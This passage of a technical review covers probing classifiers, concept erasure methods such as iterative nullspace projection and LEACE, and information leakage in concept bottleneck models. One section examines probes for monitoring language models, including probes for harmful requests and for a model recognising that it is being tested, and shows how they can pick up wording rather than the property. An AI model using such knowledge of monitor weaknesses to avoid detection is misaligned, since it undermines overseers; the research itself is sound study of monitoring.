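Zhu and colleagues propose measuring the difference in accuracy between the two probes in a small pilot study, then collecting enough training data for a theoretical bound on each probe's error to fall below half that difference. They aim for a statistical power of at least 0.8, meaning a study would detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. The recommended amounts of training data achieved this in their case studies.

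The bound doesn't support the recommendation, because it relies on a wrong count of the possible probes. For a linear probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, Zhu and colleagues count 2³² × (D + 1) possibilities, but the correct number is 2 to the power 32(D + 1). With D = 4,096 and 65,536 training examples, the correction raises the bound from 0.039 to about 1.7, which is uninformative because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. The procedure may still be a useful rule of thumb, but only the experiments support it.

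A theorem by Xu and colleagues gives a rougher guide. For suitably limited families of predictors, the error in estimated usable information shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples. More flexible families need more data. Even without noise, the amount of training data affects what a probe can learn. Hewitt and Liang found that reducing the training data raised selectivity for parts of speech, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones. The same reduction significantly lowered accuracy on the dependency task.

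### Controls for surface differences

A probe may also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property. If most of the films with a pneumothorax came from one hospital's scanner, a probe could score well by detecting the scanner. Testing the probe on random labels doesn't expose this, because randomising the labels breaks their link with the scanner as well as with the pneumothorax.

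Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, works on a case where the danger is obvious. He wants to know whether a language model saw a test's questions during training, and trains a linear probe to separate those questions from others that the model is unlikely to have seen. The two sets may differ in topic, style or length, and a probe will use any of these. He therefore fits the same kind of probe to a set of "nuisance" features that reveal nothing about the model's memory, such as text length, short runs of characters and averaged word vectors. The excess separability of a layer is

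Δ = accuracy from the layer's activations − accuracy from the nuisance features

Braun found in simulations that this correction could mislead badly. When the model had seen none of the questions, a test based on the largest Δ gave a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features and 99% of the time with 1,200. A larger set of features is harder to fit from a limited sample, so the nuisance probe becomes less accurate and Δ rises.

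His revised test measures how accuracy changes from layer to layer, so that the nuisance term cancels. It subtracts the pattern found between two groups of questions that are both new to the model, then repeats the analysis with shuffled labels to see how large a difference chance produces. The method worked in simulation but not on real models, where the correction varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results it was meant to improve. After Braun accounted for this variation, the p-value of his only significant finding rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and he drew no conclusion from it. A researcher with the scanner problem can still learn something from a nuisance baseline, especially if it matches the probe's accuracy, but the difference between the two scores is not a clean measure of what the network has learned.

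### When a probe finds nothing

Braun's audits included models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. His method found no contamination in these models either, so a negative result doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the questions. Perhaps the exposure left no trace that a linear probe can detect, or the trace was too weak to detect with the sample used.

Similarly, a chance score shows only that this probe, trained on this many examples from this layer, did not detect the property. In the example of fluid on one side of the chest, a linear probe detects nothing in the early layer, although two units in that layer fully determine the answer. So a hospital can't use a failed linear probe to show that its network holds no information about a patient's race. It can make the failure more informative by trying stronger probes and more films, and by checking that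 the same probe can detect another property of similar difficulty that the activations are known to contain. If the probe detects that property but not race, the hospital has some evidence that race is harder to read from that layer, but the information may still be there.

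## Does the network use what a probe finds?

Suppose one layer of a chest X-ray network represents each film by two numbers, a and b, where a measures how far the lung has come away from the chest wall and b is 1 for women and 0 for men. The network's pneumothorax score is a. A probe can predict sex perfectly from b, but setting b to zero on every film doesn't change any score, so the network doesn't use the information about sex that the probe finds.

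The probe would be just as accurate if the network's score were a + b, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the property. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing and says that early studies largely assumed that networks use what probes find. Later researchers tested this assumption by training networks on tasks where a property couldn't help, and by removing properties from trained networks.

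### Networks keep information they don't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They started with a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose between the three answers. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense. The probe's test sentences contained none of the tense-carrying words from its training sentences, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them.

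For one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural were also close, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the networks on the full dataset but started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random vectors, accuracy was still about the same whether tense varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

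The past-tense data probably included some present-tense sentences, because the automatic rules for labelling tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into a random half of the strings, after the first letter. A probe could identify which strings contained a c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller internal vectors retained less of this information and did the task equally well, so spare capacity may be part of the reason networks retain it.

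### Deleting a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a network uses a property, deleting it from the activations should make the network's answers worse. They deleted it by iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove gender from word vectors. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

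1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights define a direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. Replace each activation x by x − (w·x)w. The probe now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its direction as well.
4. Stop when no linear probe does better than guessing the most common value.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts a word. They added two controls. One removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, to show how much damage any deletion of that size would do. The other gives the property back to the network as an explicit label and retrains the final step. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to account for the damage. These are the results when BERT can see the word it has to predict, in percentages:

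| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal | After giving the property back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
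| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Before anything was deleted, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. Probes easily found where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 points for deleting random directions.

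The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion. But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general.

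BERT was trained to predict hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues tested it on this task, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase endings. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but lowered accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also replaced some grammatical words with words that carry more content, such as "and" with "rotate". One would expect this pattern if the deletion had removed grammatical information, and it is better evidence than the overall fall in accuracy.

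### Erasing with a single projection

Removing hundreds of directions to delete one property makes the result hard to interpret. *LEACE* (2023) proves that removing far fewer is enough. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy, or any other convex loss, can learn nothing about a property if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. If the property has two values, removing the one direction that joins the two averages is enough.

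Many edits make the averages equal, and the LEACE formula gives the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

For example, let a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6, and let only b's average differ between men and women. Setting b to 0 everywhere gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces b with 0.6a, the best linear guess at b from a, which gives a change of 0.64. Since a's average is the same for both sexes, 0.6a gives a linear probe no information about sex. Using 0.6a also preserves some of the relationship between a and b, which later layers may depend on.

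*LEACE* compared the methods on BERT, using 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, but a linear probe could still do better than guessing. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of method also changed where BERT seemed to use parts of speech, since iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE did the most at layer 11.

Other comparisons also favour smaller edits. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the line between the average vectors hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed the similarities between other words less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the amnesic experiments with iterative projection, mean projection and LEACE. In two of three cases,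 iterative projection did less damage than removing random directions, which under the rule of Elazar and colleagues counts as no evidence that the network uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE never produced this result.

Because LEACE makes such small changes, researchers can apply it at every layer in turn. *LEACE* applied it this way for parts of speech in two families of language models. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text, so lower values are better. SAL is an earlier method that also makes the averages equal but doesn't adjust for correlations within the activations.

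| Model | Unchanged | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper takes these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on parts of speech, and the contrast with random directions supports that. But the size of the effect is a doubtful measure of how much they do. After the erasure, Pythia 12B did worse than a model that ignores context and predicts words only by how common they are. A model that had lost only grammar should still predict "the" more often than a rare word, so the erasure must have disrupted something else as well.

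### What erasure misses and what else it removes

Linear erasure can leave a lot of information behind. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that after 35 rounds of erasure on word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A deep network has many hidden layers, so it may be able to use what remains. When Elazar and colleagues deleted parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If deleting a property doesn't change the output, later layers may have rebuilt it.

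Elazar and colleagues also say that a network can't use information that a probe predicts only at chance. The earlier example of fluid on exactly one side of the chest shows that this doesn't hold for linear probes.

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, even for linear probes. For example, every man might score 0 along some direction, while 90% of women score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, so LEACE leaves the direction alone, but a cut-off at 0.5 would correctly identify the sex of 95% of patients if half are women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, which would be 0.9 here.

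The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to groups within it. Suppose half of each sex has a pneumothorax, and a number u is +1 for women with a pneumothorax and men without one, and −1 for everyone else. Because u averages zero for both sexes, LEACE does not remove it, but u predicts sex perfectly among patients with a pneumothorax.

This may explain a result in *LEACE*. A classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's vectors for their biographies, and it recognised members of a profession at different rates for men and women. Erasing gender cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training each round's probe on people from a single profession.

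Erasure can also damage features that the network uses for other reasons. In the earlier example, the network's score is a. If a averages 0.5 for women and 0.3 for men because more of the women in the dataset have a pneumothorax, LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it lowers a by 0.1 for every woman and raises it by 0.1 for every man. All the scores change, although the network never reads b. Amnesic probing would suggest that the network uses sex, when it uses a sign of disease correlated with sex.

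Better training doesn't reliably stop a probe from using features other than the intended property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) set up conditions as favourable as possible for a probe to learn only that property, and the probe still gave weight to other features. Giving the property back, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a useful but not decisive check. If the retrained step recovers by relying on the new label, the label can replace what the network lost, but the network may have been using something else that was correlated with the property.

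### Probes in large language models

Researchers want to use probes to monitor language models, for instance to detect when a request is harmful or when a model recognises that someone is testing it. They usually train a probe on a small set of prompts written for the purpose, then rely on it for prompts from other sources.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders make such probes more reliable. A probe that uses a few meaningful features should, in principle, be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The study used 113 yes-or-no datasets and activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the researchers chose the autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of ordinary probe trained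 directly on the activations.

To make the comparison fair, they picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset and only then looked at its test score. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, with the probes picked for 14 of the 113 datasets. The probes brought no average benefit when training examples were scarce or unbalanced. When examples were mislabelled, a direct comparison also showed no advantage over plain logistic regression.

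For eight datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes on new kinds of prompt, such as text in another language, or questions about cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Plain logistic regression usually did better than the sparse-autoencoder probe, perhaps because the latter used irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, and according to their descriptions, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on new prompts by 0.024 on one dataset and by 0.052 on another, which tests whether a text answers a question. These improvements are small, so irrelevant features were probably only part of the problem. Eight datasets and one autoencoder are also too few to rule out that sparse-autoencoder probes do better elsewhere.

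The choice of training prompts can matter even more. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognises an evaluation. Researchers usually compute the probe's direction by taking the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. They then use this direction to separate a different set of prompts. The score is the largest |AUC − 0.5| at any layer. Two groups had used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and had reached opposite conclusions.

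Noël wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside each. He scored four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The score tended to rise with model size for 21 pairs and to fall for the other 15, with correlations ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37.

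Both published results fall within Noël's range, so the wordings that other researchers chose differ enough to matter, even if his were unusually varied. Four models may be too few for a correlation, but he also found results of both signs in two other model families. Testing more prompts with the same wording doesn't help, because different wordings rank the models differently. He estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine pairs of wordings, if the models differ as much as the published scores imply.

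Another weakness of the test set was that its "test" prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions, while its "ordinary" prompts were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with randomly swapped labels, which should carry no information about testing, and these still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, partly because the method keeps the best of many layers.

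A standard set of harmful and harmless instructions had the same problem. The probe's AUC was close to 1, but counting words again gave 0.993. A nearly perfect probe for harmful requests may therefore detect typical wording instead of harm. Researchers build truthfulness probes the same way, so those probes need the same checks, though Noël didn't test any. These scores are poor evidence that models represent harm or testing, though models may still do so.

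### Using a probe without a claim about mechanism

A hospital that has lost the record of its patients' sex could fill it in with the probe from the first example, even though the network ignores b. Similarly, a monitoring probe that detects harmful requests through their wording is still useful as long as new requests have similar wording.

For a probe's flags to be as reliable in use as in testing, harmful requests also have to be about as common as they were in the test set. Suppose a probe flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If half of the test requests are harmful, 99% of the flagged requests are harmful. In a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, only about 9% of the flagged requests are.

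People who build on a network's activations can also use a probe to spot potential problems. Ravichander and colleagues point out that probing can show what information is available in a representation, however it got there. If one hospital shares its X-ray vectors, another may train a classifier on them that uses the patient's sex, even though the original network didn't.

To claim that the network itself uses a property, a researcher has to change the property and observe the output. Belinkov describes a study in which Giulianelli and colleagues did this with a probe for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They adjusted a language model's activations in the direction that improved the probe's prediction. The model then did better on sentences that tested whether verbs agreed with their subjects, while its general performance changed little, which suggests that it used the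 information the probe had found. Where a property is visible in the input, changing it there may be safer. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* notes that this can work for simple concepts. A chest drain is a good candidate, because someone can edit it out of the X-ray and see whether the network's pneumothorax score falls.

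## How does information leak through a concept bottleneck, and how is it measured?

In principle, a concept bottleneck model needs no probe, because it computes its label only from a short list of named concepts. A doctor can read each concept's value and correct it if it is wrong. But the values are usually numbers with several digits, and those digits can hold other facts about the image. This leakage can make the label depend on findings that are not on the list.

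### Encoder, head and training schemes

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and the head f turns those into a predicted label ŷ = f(ĉ). The head is often a single layer of weights, so a reader can see how much each concept contributed. To train the model, researchers need the true values c of the concepts for every training image, as well as the true label y. Koh and colleagues had both for 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. They proposed three training schemes:

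1. Independent training fits the encoder to the true concepts and, separately, fits the head to predict the label from the true concepts.
2. Sequential training uses the same encoder but fits the head to the encoder's predictions.
3. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising λL_c + L_y, where L_c is the error on the concepts, L_y is the error on the label, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ = 0 the result is an ordinary network.

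On the knee films, the encoder predicted the concepts about equally well under all three schemes.

The designer also chooses what the encoder passes to the head for each concept. It can be a 0 or 1, a probability p, or the logit ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any real value. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "hard" for independently trained models that pass on a 0 or 1, and "soft" for jointly trained models that pass on probabilities. Concept embedding models pass on a vector instead. The encoder computes one vector v⁺ for "present" and another v⁻ for "absent", and the head receives the mixture pv⁺ + (1 − p)v⁻.

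### Two findings in one number

Suppose a model should label a film "suspicious malignancy" if it shows a mass (c) or an irregular hilum (m), but "mass" is the only concept on its list. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each finding appear in half of the films, independently of the other. The encoder gives these outputs for "mass":

| Mass (c) | Irregular hilum (m) | Correct label (y) | Encoder's output ĉ |
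|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | not suspicious | 0.05 |
| no | yes | suspicious | 0.10 |
| yes | no | suspicious | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | suspicious | 0.95 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the encoder correctly classifies every film as having a mass or not. The head can also label every film correctly by calling any film with a mass probability above 0.075 suspicious. If the head received only a yes or no for "mass", it would have to guess on films without one and could reach only 75% accuracy. A doctor who sees a 10% probability of a mass next to the label "suspicious malignancy" cannot tell that the label came from the hilum.

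Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega explain how this can happen in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Training requires each component of ĉ to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. The extra information helps predict the label whenever the concepts don't fully determine it, which Almudévar and colleagues say is typical of real tasks. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls a concept set incomplete when H(y|c), the uncertainty about the label once the concepts are known, is above zero. Here it is 0.5 bits.

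Joint training encourages this leak. The four outputs have an average concept loss of 0.11 bits, compared with 0 for an encoder that outputs exactly 0 or 1, but the label loss can fall from 0.5 bits to almost nothing. The leak therefore lowers the total loss as long as λ is below about 4.4. With a smaller signal, such as outputs of 0.001, 0.002, 0.998 and 0.999, the concept loss is only 0.002 bits, and the leak lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 230. However, the head would need very large weights to distinguish 0.001 from 0.002.

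Sequential training creates no such incentive, because the encoder is trained without the label. But an irregular hilum may look slightly like a mass and raise the mass output from 0.05 to 0.10. A head fitted to those outputs will use the difference.

### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu and colleagues raised the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They used integrated gradients and other heat-map methods to find which pixels influenced each concept prediction on the knee and bird tasks, and concluded that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This is a good reason to doubt that the concepts match their names, but it isn't direct evidence of leakage. In Koh and colleagues' bird data, all birds of a species share the same concept values, so an encoder that recognises the species by its head can predict the wing colour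 without using the wing. The heat map would then look wrong even if the prediction carried no information beyond the wing colour.

According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025), Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found weaker leakage, but still some, when the encoder passed on only 0 or 1. A 0 or 1 has no spare digits to carry extra information, so that information has to come from the encoder's mistakes. Suppose such an encoder wrongly reports a mass on one-fifth of the films that have an irregular hilum and no mass. It is still right about the mass on 95% of all films. A head that calls a film suspicious when the encoder reports a mass is right on 80% of films, instead of the 75% it would get without those mistakes, because each mistake happens to produce the correct label.

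Parisini and colleagues say that hard models have no leakage by definition, which this example contradicts. But leakage in hard models was never significantly above zero in their experiments, so the effect of such mistakes may usually be small.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues compare what the predicted concept reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

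CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the example, three-quarters of the films are suspicious, so H(y) is 0.811 bits. Knowing whether there is a mass removes 0.311 bits of this uncertainty, while the encoder's output removes all of it. The score is therefore (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811 = 0.62.

The score runs from 0 to 1, but the highest possible value here is 0.62, because the true concept already accounts for 38% of the label's entropy and a predicted concept can add at most the other 62%. When the concept is barely related to the label, the same kind of fault can produce a much higher score, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing I(c; y). The hard model that sometimes mistakes an irregular hilum for a mass scores only 0.07.

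A second score measures whether predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do. This interconcept leakage score is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the designer adds "irregular hilum" to the list, and the encoder predicts it perfectly as 0 or 1 while its output for "mass" stays as before. The true findings are independent, but the predicted ones share one bit of information. The entropy is 2 bits for ĉ and 1 bit for the hilum output, so the score is 1/√2 = 0.71. Parisini and colleagues note that such duplication can help a model correct errors, since a head that receives a wrong value for the hilum could recover the right one from the "mass" output.

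Irrelevant detail in the output lowers the second score. If the "mass" output also varied with the brightness of the film, so that it took sixteen equally likely values instead of four, its entropy would be 4 bits and the score would fall to 0.50, even though the output would reveal just as much about the hilum.

Values from different papers may not be comparable either. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both scores but divides the whole difference in mutual information by the entropies of the predicted concepts. If two concepts each have one bit of entropy and share half a bit, and both predictions also carry the extra bit m, the original formula gives 1.5/2 − 0.5/1 = 0.25 and the modified one gives (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.50.

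### What an intervention reveals

A more concrete test is to correct the concepts and see how the predicted label changes. In the example, this replaces the encoder's output with the true value, so the head receives a 0 or a 1. The head then labels every film without a mass "not suspicious", which is wrong for half of them, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Because the encoder was already right about every mass, the intervention only removed the leaked information.

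An intervention on logits can't use the exact values 0 and 1, because their logits are infinite. Almudévar and colleagues describe the usual substitutes, the 5th percentile of that component's outputs for "absent" and the 95th for "present". In the example, the 5th percentile is the logit of 0.05, the output for films with neither finding. Someone who reports that there is no mass therefore also unknowingly gives the head the information that the hilum is normal.

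Parisini and colleagues turn the test into an intervention score:

S_int = accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts − accuracy of the model's own head when given the true concepts

The first term accounts for tasks that the listed concepts can't solve or that this type of head can't learn. In the example, both terms are 75%, so the score is 0 and doesn't detect the leak, which the raw drop from 100% to 75% would have shown.

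The score also depends on how the extra information is coded. Suppose only one film in five has an irregular hilum. A head trained on the true concepts then labels 90% of films correctly, and so does the model's own head after the intervention, so the score is again 0. If we swap the first two outputs, films with neither finding get 0.10 and films with only an irregular hilum get 0.05. The output carries the same information as before, and a head with two cut-offs can still label every film correctly. But this head treats a corrected value of 0 as a sign of an irregular hilum, so after the intervention it labels every film suspicious. It is right on only 60% of them, and the score is 0.30.

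### How well the scores track each other

To test their leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues first looked for pairs of models with indistinguishable scores on standard measures. TabularToy is an artificial tabular dataset, while dSprites and 3dshapes contain computer-generated images of simple shapes.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
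| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both models look perfect on 3dshapes, but the second model's accuracy falls to about 33% when it receives the true value of every concept. This figure follows from its score of 0.674, since a head trained on the true concepts reaches 100% on this dataset. In each pair, both leakage scores identified the model that lost more accuracy under interventions.

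Across a larger set of models, the concepts-task score correlated with the intervention score on all eight datasets. The correlation ranged from 0.49 on HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images, to 0.84 on 3dshapes. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. It isn't clear which score causes the mismatch, because Parisini and colleagues regard a good result after interventions as weak evidence that a model doesn't leak.

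They also tested an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. It involves training a small network to predict each true concept j from each learned concept i, recording the AUCs in a matrix π, and comparing this with the matrix π₀ obtained from the true concepts:

OIS = (2/k) ‖π − π₀‖

where k is the number of concepts and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The bird task has 112 concepts, which means training 12,432 small networks. The score changed so much from one run to the next that it couldn't separate the models in the pairs above. For hard models, it was about as high as for models with a lot of leakage. It also ignores information about the label, so it would be zero in the one-concept example.

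A related measure, the Niche Impurity Score, estimates how much information groups of other concepts contain about a given concept. It was also very high for hard models, and it tended to fall rather than rise as leakage increased.

These criticisms come from Parisini and colleagues, who designed a competing measure. They overstate one comparison by saying that both of their scores outperformed the Oracle Impurity Score on every dataset. The concepts-task score did, but on three of the eight datasets the interconcept score had a slightly lower correlation with the intervention score than the Oracle Impurity Score did.

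### Four causes of leakage

The simplest cause of leakage is weak supervision of the concepts. When Parisini and colleagues raised λ, leakage fell but levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, the models often learned the label poorly or began to leak more.

An encoding that can express more than the true concept also makes leakage easier. Models that used logits leaked more than models that used probabilities, and raising λ helped them less. The example suggests that this is because strong supervision pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes a leak hard to read from the probabilities but not much harder to read from the logits. The logits of 0.05 and 0.10 differ by 0.75, and those of 0.001 and 0.002 still differ by 0.69.

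The third cause is an incomplete list of concepts, as in the example. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread elsewhere in the body, so the model may store signs of this in a concept such as tumour grade. They tested the effect by removing a large share of the concepts from five datasets. This lowered the accuracy of a head trained on the true concept values to between 66% and 84%, and leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

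A head that is too simple for the task can cause leakage even if the list is complete. In the earlier example of fluid on exactly one side of the chest, a linear head can't compute the label from the true values for left and right. But joint training could produce these outputs:

| Fluid | Output for left | Output for right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither side | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| left only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
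| right only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| both sides | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

Every output is on the correct side of 0.5, and a linear head can now find the label by checking whether the sum exceeds 1.25. Parisini and colleagues gave models with linear heads a non-linear task and found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons. High values of λ generally didn't offset the increase.

Concept embedding models have the most expressive encoding. Their label accuracy depended on how much information about the label the vectors contained and was unrelated to concept accuracy. Earlier work removed up to 90% of the bird concepts from such a model with almost no effect on its label accuracy, so the remaining concepts can hardly have restricted what reached the head.

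Parisini and colleagues also report that, in these models, a higher λ led to vectors that revealed more about other concepts. Unlike the scores for single numbers, this measurement doesn't subtract what the true concepts reveal about each other, so some of the increase may reflect better predictions where concepts are correlated.

### Two alternatives on the same example

Makonnen and colleagues measure what the predicted concepts reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true ones:

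I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits in the example, the same as the difference in the concepts-task score before dividing by H(y). The two measures can disagree, because for a single concept

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ)

The last term is the useful information about the true concept that the prediction has lost. A leak and an error can therefore cancel out in the concepts-task score. If the "mass" output tracked only the hilum, both terms on the right would be 0.5 bits and the score would be 0.

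The measure of Makonnen and colleagues would still be 0.5 bits, but it misses a different case. It uses all the listed concepts together, so once "irregular hilum" is on the list, the "mass" output can duplicate it without affecting the result. The concepts-task score for "mass" would still be 0.62.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a third approach. They order the concepts by their correlation with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the first ℓ true ones. If the predicted concepts work better, the difference in F1 score counts as leakage:

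LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k(1 − average F1 with true concepts))

The next table applies the measures to four versions of the "mass" encoder. It shows each version's output for films with neither finding, only an irregular hilum, only a mass, and both.

| Encoder's outputs | Concept accuracy | CTL | Intervention score | I(y; ĉ given c), bits | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 | 100% | 0.62 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
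| 0.10, 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 | 100% | 0.62 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LEAK is zero in the second row because no single cut-off can use the extra information. Zero is correct for a model with a linear head, which couldn't use that information either, but not for a model with a more flexible head. In the third row, concept accuracy reveals a fault that doesn't show up in the concepts-task score, so it makes sense to report both.

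### Errors in the estimates

The calculations above use exact probabilities, but researchers have to estimate mutual information from a limited sample. Parisini and colleagues use a method based on the distances between neighbouring data points. Its bias depends on the number of dimensions, so they can't fairly subtract an estimate for a single number from an estimate for a vector. They therefore omit the subtraction for concept embedding models.

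Replacing negative values with zero adds a small upward bias. If a model has no leakage and the estimate for each concept has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average score will be about 0.008 instead of zero.

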